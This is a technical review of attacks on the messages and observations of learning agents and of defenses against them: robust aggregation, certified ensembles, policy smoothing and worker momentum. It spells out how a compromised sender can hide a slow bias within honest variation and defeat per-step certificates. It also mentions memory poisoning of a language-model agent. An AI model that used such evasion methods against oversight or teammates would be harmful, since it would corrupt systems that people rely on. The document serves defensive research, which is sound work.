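Trimming can fail even when it removes every false value, as an example from reinforcement learning shows. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, studied agents that each receive a private reward and try to learn the team's average reward. Each agent adjusts its estimate after seeing its own reward, sends the adjusted parameters to its neighbours, and then replaces its parameters with a trimmed mean of everyone's.

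In the example, the world has two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and the estimate is a straight line. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. The correct line therefore has an intercept of 2 and a slope of −4. A fourth agent always sends an intercept of 5 and a slope of −10.

The trimmed mean discards the highest and the lowest of the four values for each parameter, so the attacker's numbers never enter the average. But when the rule cuts the false intercept of 5, it also cuts the lowest honest intercept, and the remaining two are too high on average. Similarly, the remaining slopes are too low. In the simulation by Figura and colleagues, the estimate for state 0 rose above 3, the highest reward any honest agent received there.

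The exact level follows from finding the parameters at which the average update is zero.

| State | Honest rewards | True average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 1 | −3, −2, −1 | −2 | −2.5 |

In state 0, a single trimmed update has a target of 2.5, an error of 0.5, but the estimate ends up wrong by 1.5. In state 1, the low slope makes the estimate too low, so the agents raise the intercept further. The slope has no effect in state 0, so the estimate there has the intercept's full error.

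Error can accumulate even though a trimmed mean is guaranteed to stay within the range of the honest messages. Each honest agent starts its next adjustment from the biased parameters, so that range moves with the error. The same can happen in a team of acting agents if honest members base their messages on what they have accepted from others.

Figura and colleagues propose trimming a single number per neighbour, an estimate of how far that neighbour's reward differed from its prediction, instead of trimming each parameter separately. This gives the attacker fewer ways to combine errors. They still guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood of a good policy, with some error left over.

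### From gradients to messages

The argument partly carries over to agents that exchange messages while they act. A compromised sender can hide a small bias within the normal variation among honest messages, and a rule that looks only at the current round cannot detect that the same sender is always on the high side. But teammates usually keep their identities, so a receiver can track each sender across rounds, as a server can when it knows who sent what. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) shows analytically that, in networks of machines that must agree on a vector, accumulating evidence against each sender lets the network identify smaller persistent deviations in the long run. However, keeping the evidence longer makes the condition for the network to remain stable stricter.

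The theorem does not apply to a team of seven. It requires at least 4(1 + log t) compromised senders, so that the attackers can match the random count in every round. That is four for a single round and 23 for 100 rounds, so one compromised sender is never enough. This matters little for the median and the trimmed mean, because their bias in the running example comes from a direct calculation. But the theorem leaves open whether a small team could defend itself with a cleverer rule that remembers past messages without recording who sent them.

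Training also has a single fixed objective, which helps the defender. Honest workers compute their gradients at the model's current parameters, so when the parameters drift, the honest gradients push them back. The term μ·x in the drift equation represents this push. In the running example, honest teammates report how far the target moved, regardless of the position stored in the receiver's memory, so their reports don't correct errors in that position. This is the case μ = 0, where the error never levels off.

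Other differences favour the receiver, such as short episodes and its own observations. A server with a small clean dataset has a similar advantage, because it can use it to score how trustworthy the workers' messages are. Ruan and colleagues exclude such methods from their analysis because clean data are often unavailable.

The theorem also assumes that honest workers differ only by random noise, which averages out over time for each worker. But teammates often differ in lasting ways. One robot may have a better view, or a sensor that always reads 0.3 m high. A compromised sender that always overstates by 0.3 m then has the same record as an honest one with that sensor, so even a receiver that tracks who sent each message cannot tell the two apart from their records alone.

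This difference limits how accurate training can be. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, proved that when honest workers hold different kinds of data, an error of order √(ρδ)·ζ in the gradient remains after any number of rounds. Here ζ measures how much the honest workers' true gradients differ, and ρδ has the same role as κ. Their proof also uses two problems that have different answers but for which some robust rule returns the same output. It covers methods that can combine a worker's past gradients and in which the server can use all its past results, but not methods in which the server scores individual workers.

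Ruan and colleagues likewise found that if workers average their own gradients over time, the part of the error caused by noise disappears and the part caused by real differences among workers stays. They cite a lower bound for every deterministic algorithm, including those that track which worker sent each gradient. When one worker in seven is compromised, that bound is about a fifth of the variance among the true gradients, using the simplest measure of differences among honest workers.

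### Attackers that change places

Tracking names works only if the compromised senders stay the same. In the example with 100 workers, suppose the attacker could control a different set of up to 24 in each round and choose at random which workers send the unusual value. Over 100 rounds, each worker would send it about four times, as in the problem with no attack. The complete record, including names, would look the same in both problems, so the lower bound would apply to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues point to registration of all participants as a simple protection against workers that impersonate others. Registration helps less if the attacker alters messages in transit, which Baruch and colleagues list as another way to carry out their attack.

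Dorfman and colleagues found a way to limit this damage without a long memory. If each worker averages many independent gradients before sending a result, the honest workers' results vary less, so an attacker can hide only a smaller bias among them. Doing this in full would take on the order of T gradients per worker in each of T rounds. Their method usually computes only a few gradients and occasionally a great many, and it combines them so that the bias is on average about as small as with T. The expected number of gradients per worker in each round grows only with log T. The method uses nothing from earlier rounds, so the set of compromised workers can change from one round to the next. An extended version also allows the set to change in the middle of a round, and it can tolerate about √T such rounds (on the order of 100 in 10,000) without converging at a slower rate.

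A defender can replace history with repeated samples within a round. In the running example, if each teammate measured the same movement 100 times and sent the average, its noise would fall from 1 m to 0.1 m, and the largest bias an attacker could give the median would fall from 0.20 m to 0.02 m. The teammates would have to finish measuring before the target moved again. The measurement errors would also have to be independent, so averaging would not correct a sensor that always reads high.

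## What have experiments on reinforcement learning agents shown about attacks spread over time?

Most experiments on attacked reinforcement learning agents limit how far the attacker may change an input at each step, then measure the victim's total reward over the episode. They differ in how the attacker may coordinate one step with the next, which determines how closely the attack resembles slow drift. In several, the attacker changes a single agent's observations instead of messages. False observations enter the agent's network much as false messages do, but there are no teammates or aggregation rule to limit their effect.

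### Four kinds of attacker

The simplest attacker treats each step separately. It adds whichever perturbation p_t, of size at most ε, is most likely to change the victim's action at that step. Such an attacker has no reason to keep pushing in the same direction. In the running example, a high report shifts the median as far as a low one, so an attacker who wanted only the largest immediate error could choose between them by tossing a coin. After 100 steps, its contributions would typically add up to about 2 m, compared with 20 m for an attacker who always reports high.

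A second approach is to choose which steps to attack, which also makes the attacker harder to notice. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) review these methods in *Finding the Weakest Link*. All of them were developed against single agents. A common rule is to attack only when the victim scores its best action far above its worst, because a wrong action does the most harm then. Other attackers simulate an attack before launching it or train a network to choose when to attack.

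For a receiver with memory, how much the timing of an attack matters depends on the retention factor, a. Suppose the attacker in the running example can lie at only 10 of 100 steps. With a = 1, the drift is 2 m whichever steps it picks. With a = 0.9, ten consecutive lies at the end leave an error of 1.3 m, while ten evenly spaced lies never produce an error of more than about 0.3 m.

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train an attacker over whole episodes, rewarding it for lowering the victim's reward. The attacker can therefore do less harm now in order to do more later. Xue and colleagues attacked messages this way, and Sun and colleagues used a learned attacker to test their message ensemble.

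### Perturbations that can change only slowly

The fourth kind of attacker has to change its perturbation gradually. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, define temporally-coupled perturbations by two limits:

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄

The first limit, ε, caps the size of each perturbation, and the second, ε̄, caps the change from one step to the next. Liang and colleagues compare the second limit to wind, which seldom blows hard to the southeast one moment and to the northwest the next. They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε, so an attacker needs at least ten steps to go from a full push in one direction to a full push in the opposite direction. A constant push always satisfies the second limit, but a slow swing back and forth can too, and its effects on a memory would largely cancel. The definition therefore includes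 slow drift but is broader.

An attacker bound by ε alone could carry out every coupled attack, because the second limit only removes options. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the two attackers have the same options. A perfect attacker without the second limit would therefore do at least as much harm as a coupled one.

Trained attackers can still miss strong attacks. Liang and colleagues attacked agents protected by WocaR, an earlier defense that trains an agent against estimated worst cases. The attack worked well with the limit ε̄ set to 0.02, but the agent's reward recovered as they loosened the limit. They suggest that the limit helps the attacker by narrowing its search, and that pushes from one side unbalance the victim more than alternating pushes do. The unrestricted attackers could have used the same strong attacks but didn't find them, so tests that relied on those attackers made the agents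 look more robust than they were.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, loosen the limit as the episode goes on. They studied single agents that earn reward for moving and incur a cost for unsafe behaviour, such as crossing a boundary. The permitted change grows at each step in proportion to the size of the last perturbation:

ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α·‖p_{t−1}‖

If ε̄ starts at ε/5, α is 0.1 and the attacker always pushes at full strength, the permitted change reaches 2ε after 18 steps. The attacker can then reverse direction freely, so the rule restricts reversals only early in an episode.

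Xu and colleagues' results for an agent with no defense are mixed. The coupled attack caused the highest safety cost in only one of four tasks, where the cost was 242, against 49 for the next most harmful attack. In another task, even random perturbations caused a higher cost than the coupled attack. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, because the coupled attack was designed to lower reward and raise cost together, while the other attacks had different objectives. Xu and colleagues also trained agents to withstand coupled attacks, and these agents had much lower costs in three of the four tasks. But in all four tasks they earned more reward under the coupled attack than without any attack. The attack was meant to lower reward, so it was probably not the worst one possible.

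### Training against a population of attackers

Liang and colleagues proposed a defense called GRAD, for Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense. An agent trained against one attacker may fail against the next, so GRAD builds up a collection of agents and a collection of attackers:

1. Play every agent against every attacker and record the average reward in a table.
2. Find an equilibrium of the table, meaning a mixture of agents and a mixture of attackers such that neither side gains by changing its mixture.
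3. Train a new agent against the mixture of attackers, and a new attacker against the mixture of agents.
4. Add both to the collections and repeat until new training brings neither side a real gain.

This process provably reaches an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed length and the agent chooses from a finite list of actions. The experiments used continuous actions, which the proof does not cover.

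The agents learned to move five simulated bodies, ranging from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. Liang and colleagues then trained new attackers from scratch against each trained agent. Under coupled attacks on observations, agents using GRAD earned on average 45% more reward than those using the strongest earlier defense. When the attacker altered both observations and actions, agents using GRAD earned at least 10% more on every body and about 30% more on several.

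Another test, closer to slow drift, applied the limit on change to the mean of the last ten perturbations. The table shows the reward per episode.

| Body | Best earlier defense | GRAD | GRAD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2334 | 2869 | 23% |
| Walker | 2619 | 3134 | 20% |
| Half-cheetah | 4228 | 4439 | 5% |
| Ant | 3229 | 3617 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 2017 | 2736 | 36% |

GRAD's lead on the half-cheetah is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Its agents also trained for 10 to 20 million steps, compared with 2 to 10 million for one group of rival methods, so some of the difference may come from the extra training. On a single graphics processor, GRAD takes about 20 hours for the simpler bodies and 40 for the ant and the humanoid.

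GRAD's agents carried memory in an LSTM with 64 units, so false observations could have accumulated there. But error can also accumulate in the body, since a robot that leans a little further at each step eventually falls over, even if it measures its lean exactly. Under coupled attacks, the agents trained with WocaR tended to fall to one side.

Tests of attacks on actions make this explanation more plausible. The attacker changed what the body did, but the agent still received true observations. On the humanoid, GRAD's lead over the other defenses was 17% under unrestricted action attacks and 40% under coupled ones. Persistence seems to have mattered even though no false input entered the agent's memory. Liang and colleagues measured only total reward, so their results don't show how much of the harm from false observations came through the hidden state and how much through the body.

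### What learned liars did to teams

Xue and colleagues gave a learned attacker control of one randomly chosen member's messages in trained teams. The attacker received a small penalty for large changes, but their size had no hard limit.

One team had three predators, with up to 60 steps to catch six prey on a 7 × 7 grid. The predators used CommNet, in which each agent receives the average of its teammates' messages. At the start of the attacker's training, when its perturbations were little more than noise, the team's reward hardly fell. After training, the attacker cut the reward by about 40%, or by 33% in a version of the task that penalised failed attempts at a catch.

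The attacks did less damage to teams that used TarMAC, in which each receiver learns how much weight to give each message. At a traffic junction with up to 5 cars, these teams' success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2%. On a larger map with up to 20 cars, it fell from 94.9% to 88.8%, though results there varied by about 7 points.

Xue and colleagues then trained a filter that flags suspicious messages and tries to restore their original content. The filter brought the predators' reward back near its old level. But when the researchers froze the filter and let the attacker keep learning, the reward fell again, by about 30% in one version of the game and 20% in the other. In response, they trained populations of filters and attackers, the approach that GRAD later used for single agents. This raised the predators' expected reward against adaptive attackers from 40.7 to 41.8 in the easier version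 and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the harder one. The filter processes each message without using the sender's earlier messages, so, like a median, it cannot detect that one sender always errs in the same direction.

Blumenkamp and Prorok put no limit on their selfish agent's messages. They also tested the agent without communication, which separates the harm done by its messages from the harm done by its behaviour. In two tasks, six agents earned reward for each map cell they were the first to visit. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking one another. The table gives the average reward of each cooperative agent.

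| Task | No selfish agent | Selfish agent, silent | Selfish agent, communicating | Communicating, after the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a map | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Covering half a map | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Messages account for most of the loss in every row, and nearly all of it in the last. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to translate messages back into maps so they could see what the selfish agent was sending. The cooperative agents reported truthfully where they had been, while the selfish one sent false maps that distorted the other agents' estimates of which cells the team had already covered.

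These agents had no recurrent layer, so a false message could not persist in a hidden state. It could still have lasting effects on the environment, because a cooperative agent that turns away from an unvisited cell may find it taken when it returns. Blumenkamp and Prorok plotted reward over the episode, which shows when the team does worse but not whether any agent's beliefs are drifting.

### Choosing the message, the victim and the moment

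Standen and colleagues studied an attacker who alters some of the messages reaching one agent and knows that agent's network completely. Their method measures how much a small change in each incoming message would alter the victim's scores for its actions. The attacker picks the agent most exposed to such changes and alters the messages that influence it most, but only at steps where their combined influence exceeds a threshold.

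The method also changes the attacker's goal. A standard attacker tries to make the victim take any action other than the one it intended, but a well-trained agent often has a second choice that is nearly as good. Standen and colleagues instead push the victim towards the action it rates worst, or towards all poor actions in proportion to how poor they are.

The experiments covered five tasks: a navigation game and two predator–prey games with three agents each, and two traffic junctions with up to 5 and up to 20 cars. In each task, the agents either shared their full observations or used RIAL, a method in which they learn to send one of four short signals. The attacker could change each chosen message by a distance of at most 1 and attacked at roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of an episode's steps. The combined methods improved the attack in half of the resulting 30 scenarios. Ranking messages by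 influence did as well as or better than choosing them at random in 29 of the 30, but that count includes scenarios where neither had much effect.

Results from the large traffic junction show how much an attack's effect can depend on which agent is attacked and when. When agents shared observations and were not attacked, there were 0.14 collisions per episode. The table compares three attackers that attacked at about half the steps.

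| How the attacker chose the victim and the moment | Attacked steps on which the victim's action changed | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the victim's highest score to its lowest | 100% | 0.16 |
| Difference between the victim's highest and lowest scores | 96% | 15.2 |
| Influence of the messages, aiming for the worst action | 99% | 18.0 |

The attackers in the first two rows altered randomly chosen messages and had the same goal at each step. Both changed nearly every action they targeted, but only one caused crashes, presumably because the other attacked at moments when stopping or going made little difference. The number of changed actions can therefore be a very poor measure of an attack's harm.

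More frequent attacks sometimes did less harm. When the influence-based attacker attacked at 75% of steps instead of 50%, collisions fell from 18.0 to 14.1. In the navigation game with shared observations, most attacks at 25% of steps raised the team's reward. Standen and colleagues think the agents had learned imperfect behavior that a forced change of action sometimes improved. Teams using RIAL were much harder to hurt, and no attack on them at the large junction caused more than 0.67 collisions per episode.

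None of the agents had a defense. The method ranks messages by their influence on the victim's current scores, so it measures a different kind of harm from slow drift. A message that barely affects those scores but leaves a lasting error in memory would rank low, and an attacker using this method could miss the messages that matter most for drift. The small effect of these attacks on RIAL teams is therefore no evidence that such teams would resist a slow attack.

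### No known test of the full combination

No known experiment combines a robust aggregation rule, a recurrent receiver and a slow drift, although a small experiment could easily have gone unnoticed. Zhang, Zheng and Chen aimed the attack they named "Slow Drift" at teams of language models. The table shows how close the reinforcement learning studies come to combining all three elements.

| Study | Is the receiver recurrent? | Do messages enter its hidden state? | Limit on the attacker | Was damage traced over time? |
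|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenkamp and Prorok | No | No hidden state | None | Yes, as reward during the episode |
| Xue and colleagues | TarMAC: yes. CommNet: not reported | TarMAC: yes. CommNet: not reported | Penalty on the size of each change, no fixed limit | No |
| Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* | Yes | No, only observations | Any size, each message altered with a fixed probability | No |
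| Standen and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Size per message, and share of steps per episode | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | No messages, but false observations do | Size per step, and change between steps | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Not reported | No messages | Size per step, and a growing limit on change | No |

Xue and colleagues tested TarMAC, whose agents have a memory that takes in messages, against an attacker trained on whole episodes. But TarMAC combines messages with learned weights and has no robust rule to limit a bad sender's influence. The published results are success rates and average team rewards, so readers cannot tell whether the attacker biased the agents steadily or caused a few well-timed mistakes.

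Yu and colleagues come closest to comparing defenses for agents that use both messages and memory. They tested teams of five in three search and collection games. Their own defense, ADMAC, lets each message add to or subtract from the receiver's preference for each action, and a trained estimator lowers the weight of messages that look unreliable. They compared it with the message ensemble of Sun and colleagues, which follows the consensus of the incoming messages. ADMAC did best overall. The ensemble gave some protection, but its teams finished slowly even without an attack because it ignores information that only one teammate has.

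The result provides little evidence about drift. ADMAC updates an agent's hidden state only from that agent's own observations, so a false message can affect the state only indirectly, by changing what the agent does and therefore what it sees next. The attacker also altered each message independently to spoil the current decision, so no single sender repeatedly biased the agent in the same direction.

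ADMAC's training might even teach it to accept slow drift. Yu and colleagues label a message reliable if it favours the action the agent would have chosen without interference. A slow-drift attacker's messages count as reliable because each one's bias is too small to change that action. The harm to ADMAC itself would be limited, since it keeps messages out of its hidden state. If a receiver that stores messages in memory used the same labels, it would learn to trust each slightly biased message and then store it.

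## Do certified message defenses still hold over a whole episode?

Tests with trained attackers can miss strong attacks, so some researchers look instead for certificates, which are proofs that a defended agent behaves acceptably under every attack within a stated limit. The main example for messages between agents is the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) from Sun and colleagues. Its guarantee for a single action is sound, but whether it extends to a whole episode depends on what the receiver remembers.

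### A vote among small groups of messages

AME has two stages:

1. During training, nobody attacks. At each step the receiver draws k of its incoming messages at random and learns to act on those alone, together with its own history.
2. After training, the receiver runs the same network on every possible group of k messages, and each group yields a suggested action. If the receiver chooses from a list of actions, such as directions to move, it takes the one with the most votes. If its actions are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median suggestion in each coordinate.

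With nine agents, the receiver gets eight messages. Suppose two senders are compromised and k is 2. Of the 28 possible pairs of messages, 15 contain only honest messages and 13 contain at least one false one. When the receiver chooses from a list of actions, the winner therefore needs more than 13 votes, which guarantees that at least one honest pair supports it. The receiver can check this at every step by counting votes, provided it knows an upper limit on the number of compromised senders.

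For continuous actions, honest groups only need to form a majority. The median then lies within the range of the honest suggestions, whatever the false messages contain. With two compromised senders among eight, k can be at most 2.

| k | Groups | Honest groups | Groups with a false message | Honest majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 13 | Yes |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | 36 | No |

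A larger k gives the network more information. In tests by Sun and colleagues, it raised the reward when there was no attack but increased the risk when there was one.

The action certificate guarantees that the receiver takes an action that some honest group would have suggested, or one within the honest range, but it does not remove the per-step bias. If k is 1 and each suggestion is the reported movement, AME returns the median of the reports. In the running example, one compromised sender among seven could shift that median by 0.20 m at every step.

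### From one action to total reward

Sun and colleagues also give a reward certificate for receivers that choose from a list of actions. If the vote condition holds at every step, the total reward under attack is at least the lowest total the receiver could get by acting on randomly drawn groups without an attack. They argue that an honest group would have suggested each action taken under attack, so some attack-free run contains the same actions and earns the same reward.

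This guarantee refers to the unluckiest run, not the average one. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating it by running the trained network without an attack. But each of the 100 steps draws from 28 pairs, so the sample may never include the worst sequence. An attacker who steered every step towards the worst honest suggestion could cause a run that random draws almost never produce.

For continuous actions the guarantee is

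value under attack ≥ value without attack − (ε_R + γ·V_max·ε_P)/(1 − γ)

Value means expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the honest range. ε_P is the largest difference in the probabilities of the next state, summed over all states, and V_max is the largest possible value. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up a small loss at every step, as dividing by 1 − a does in the drift equation.

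The bound can easily become too loose to guarantee anything. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the most the receiver could earn, V_max, can be as high as 100. With ε_R and ε_P both at 0.01, the subtracted term is also 100.

### Does the history include earlier messages?

Both certificates compare suggestions made with the same interaction history, τ. Sun and colleagues call τ the agent's own history but never specify whether it includes the messages the agent has received.

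If τ contains only the receiver's observations and actions, the proof for a list of actions works. The same actions and random outcomes lead to the same observations, so the attacked run and its attack-free counterpart have the same history throughout. If τ also contains messages, the two histories can differ from the second step onwards. The action certificate remains true, but it now describes what a receiver whose memory is already wrong would do with honest messages.

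The continuous proof has a similar gap. It assigns a range of honest actions to each state of the world but has no term for changes that false messages make to the agent's memory.

The appendices describe three test tasks, and the receiver's memory differs among them.

| Task | Steps per episode | What the receiver carries forward |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting food on a map | 200 | A list of the latest message from each teammate |
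| Managing a shop's stock | 50 | No messages |
| Classifying an image from small patches | 5 | An LSTM state that takes in the average of the messages |

In the food task, old messages stay in memory, each in its sender's place on the list. AME draws its groups from that list, so an old false message affects only the groups that include its sender. This protection depends on the compromised senders staying the same. The threat model limits how many messages can be false at each step, but not who sends them. If the attacker could corrupt a new pair of senders at each step, all eight entries could be false after four steps.

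In the image task, the hidden state does contain earlier messages. Each of the 28 pairs would also produce a different new hidden state, and Sun and colleagues do not specify which one the receiver keeps.

The experiments show little about drift. In the food and stock tasks, receivers using AME earned about as much reward with one or two compromised senders as with none, while undefended receivers sometimes did worse than ones that got no messages. But the networks in those tasks had no hidden state where a bias could accumulate. AME also held up against learned attackers in the image task, but a bias had only five steps to accumulate there.

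### A receiver that passes every check and is still wrong

An example shows what can happen when messages enter the memory. A target stands still 10 m to the left of a receiver. The receiver knows this at the start but cannot see the target. At each step, eight teammates report how far the target has moved, with positive numbers meaning to the right. Their sensors have constant errors of −0.7, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3, +0.5 and +0.7 m.

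The receiver has to point a camera left or right. For each of the 28 possible pairs of its eight reports, it adds the pair's average to the remembered position and counts a vote for the side where the result falls. It then adds the median of all eight reports to the remembered position. Without an attack, that median is zero, the remembered position stays at −10 m, and every vote is for left at every step.

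Now an attacker takes over the two teammates with the lowest readings and makes both report +0.7 m. An honest teammate reports the same number, so neither lie stands out. The median rises to +0.4 m.

| Step | Remembered position before the vote | Votes for left | Votes for right | More than 13 votes for the winner? | Camera correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.0 m | 28 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
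| 24 | −0.8 m | 28 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 27 | +0.4 m | 0 | 28 | Yes | No |
| 100 | +29.6 m | 0 | 28 | Yes | No |

At steps 25 and 26 the pairs disagree, but the winning action still has at least 15 votes. The action certificate therefore holds at all 100 steps. At step 100, even the honest pairs vote right, because they add small movements to a remembered position of +29.6 m.

The reward certificate fails. If the receiver earns one point for each step the camera points the right way, it earns 100 points without an attack, whichever pairs it draws, but only 25 under attack.

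Several designs avoid this failure. The receiver can keep messages out of its hidden state, or store them separately by sender as in the food task. A recurrent receiver could also keep a separate hidden state for each pair of senders throughout the episode. As long as the compromised senders stay the same, 15 of the 28 hidden states never receive a false message.

Separate memories make the guarantee valid again, but they can't ensure that the guaranteed performance is high. In the example, the honest pair with errors of +0.5 and +0.7 m drifts right by 0.6 m per step without any attack, so the worst attack-free run also performs poorly.

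Another option is to let the receiver use only a fixed number of recent inputs. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) derives certificates for such models and tests them on speech detection and activity recognition. The guarantee covers average performance over the whole stream and does not weaken as the stream gets longer. However, a window doesn't suit a receiver that must add up every movement since the start.

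### Small chances of failure add up

When AME uses every group, its action certificate is deterministic. The number of groups becomes large when there are many agents, so Sun and colleagues also offer a version that samples only some of the groups at each step, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

That probability can be low. With 28 pairs, 15 of them honest, leaving out three at random lowers the guarantee for continuous actions to 86% per step. Using nine pairs lowers it to 60%. These figures assume the worst possible attack. In practice, AME did much better than an undefended receiver even when it used a single random pair.

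If a guarantee holds with 99% probability at each step and failures at different steps are independent, the chance that it holds for all 100 steps of an episode is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Without independence, the chance could be zero, because the 1% chances of failure add up to 100% if no two failures happen in the same episode. To be 95% sure of the whole episode without assuming independence, the receiver would need a 99.95% guarantee at each step.

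The guarantee can fail on a step without the attack succeeding there. If the attack does succeed, how long the harm lasts depends on the retention factor.

Certificates for whole teams have the same problem. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates how far each agent's observation can change in a given state before its action changes, and uses the least robust agent's limit for the team. A limit for one state does not determine an episode's reward, because one changed action can lead the team into different states.

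### One budget for the whole episode

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly and let individual actions change. They study a single agent whose observations an attacker alters. The attacker can see everything that has happened so far and may alter some steps more than others, but the whole sequence of perturbations must fit a budget B:

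√(‖ε_1‖² + ‖ε_2‖² + … + ‖ε_T‖²) ≤ B

Here ε_t is the perturbation at step t. If every perturbation has size d, the total over T steps is √(T·d²) = d√T. A perturbation of size 0.1 at each of 100 steps therefore uses a budget of 1.

The defense, called policy smoothing, adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each observation before the agent acts. Suppose the smoothed agent achieves some result, such as a total reward above a threshold, with probability at least p when nobody attacks. Then under any attack within the budget, it achieves that result with probability at least

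Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table assumes p = 99% and a constant push of a tenth of σ.

| Steps | B/σ | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 98.7% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 96.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 90.8% |
| 400 | 2 | 62.8% |
| 900 | 3 | 25.0% |

This certificate still holds when the agent's history is contaminated. The proof allows each step to depend on everything before it, including earlier perturbations, so it covers an agent with a hidden state. In the experiments, the agents used up to five recent observations at once, and a false observation stayed false each time an agent reused it.

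Slow drift is a worst case for this bound. In a memory that adds its inputs, the accumulated push after T steps is d·T and the accumulated smoothing noise is σ√T, so their ratio is d√T/σ, which equals B/σ. If success means keeping the sum below a threshold, a steady push lowers the probability of success to the guaranteed minimum. Kumar and colleagues prove the bound is tight with a different example, a one-step game in which the attacker uses the whole budget at once.

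By the same calculation, the receiver in the running example would have to add noise of 2 m at each step to keep B/σ at 1 for 100 steps against a steady push of 0.20 m. After 100 steps, that noise would cause a typical error of 20 m, as large as the drift. Smoothing is more useful when the task tolerates noisy inputs.

Kumar and colleagues tested the certificate on four games and control tasks, using 10,000 episodes to estimate the reward without an attack. In pole balancing and a single round of the video game Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under an actual attack. For a full game of Pong, played to 21 goals, the certificate gave no useful guarantee. They explain that the bound allows for a perturbation that affects all later rewards, whereas the rounds of Pong are only loosely connected. But when a receiver's memory adds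 up its inputs, an early perturbation can affect later rewards in the way the bound allows for.

Policy smoothing also assumes that perturbations are limited in size, whereas AME allows a compromised sender to send anything. To use smoothing on messages, a receiver would first need a rule that limits how far any sender can move the combined message. A median limits this movement only relative to the spread of the honest messages, so the designer would have to assume a maximum spread before calculating B.

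### Certificates since 2025

Recent work has extended certificates that set a budget for the whole episode, but it still covers only single agents that receive false observations. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) keeps the budget of Kumar and colleagues and trains agents to have a larger certified radius, which is the total perturbation that the guarantee can cover.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) allows other ways of adding up the perturbations. Its budget raises each perturbation's size to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so a constant perturbation of size d over T steps uses d·T^(1/p). Over 100 steps this is 100d for p = 1, 10d for p = 2 and about 3.2d for p = 4, so a slow attack uses up its budget more slowly when p is larger.

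Li and colleagues also certify a measure that penalises variable rewards as well as low ones. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed scores than agents trained only for average reward, especially with large attack budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered those scores.

The recent defense most similar to AME, from *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), protects stored memories instead of incoming messages. A language-model agent retrieves 20 relevant entries from its long-term memory, then answers five times, each time using five of those entries drawn at random. A judge classifies the answers as correct or malicious, and the agent goes with the majority. If one of the 20 entries is false, each draw of five misses it with probability 75%, and the chance of a malicious majority is at most 10.4%. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 93–100% without the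 defense.

This certificate covers a contaminated memory, but only for a fixed number of false entries and one question at a time. By Sharma's formula, the 10.4% limit rises to about 40% with two false entries among the 20 and to about 68% with three. An attacker who can keep adding entries can therefore weaken the guarantee.

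## Does averaging or clipping each sender's messages over time help?

Averaging or clipping each sender's messages over time helps a good deal in distributed training, where researchers developed these methods. Averaging one worker's messages over many rounds cancels much of the random noise found in honest messages but leaves a constant bias unchanged, so the bias is easier to detect. The benefit shrinks when the attacker knows the defense, and when agents report on changing conditions, the averaged reports lag behind real changes.

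### Averaging before combining

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed worker momentum as their answer to the lower bound on rules that ignore who sent what. In round t each worker computes its gradient g_t as usual, but sends a running average instead:

m_t = (1 − β)·g_t + β·m_{t−1}

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1−β) rounds, or 10 rounds when β is 0.9. Karimireddy and colleagues estimate that averaging reduces the variance of honest senders' noise by about the same factor. For independent noise, the exact long-run factor is (1+β)/(1−β), or 19 when β is 0.9, but averaging leaves a constant bias unchanged.

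If the honest teammates in the running example averaged their reports this way, the standard deviation of their messages would fall from 1 m to 0.23 m. A previously unremarkable constant lie of 1 m would then be more than four standard deviations from the honest mean. A smaller lie could still go undetected, but the largest bias per step would shrink with the honest spread, from 0.20 m to about 0.05 m.

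Each sender's messages have to be averaged over time before they are combined across senders, because an average of medians keeps the full bias of 0.20 m. The lower bound does not apply to worker momentum, because each average uses only one worker's own earlier gradients.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with worker momentum and a sufficiently robust aggregation rule, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of the order

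√((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ))

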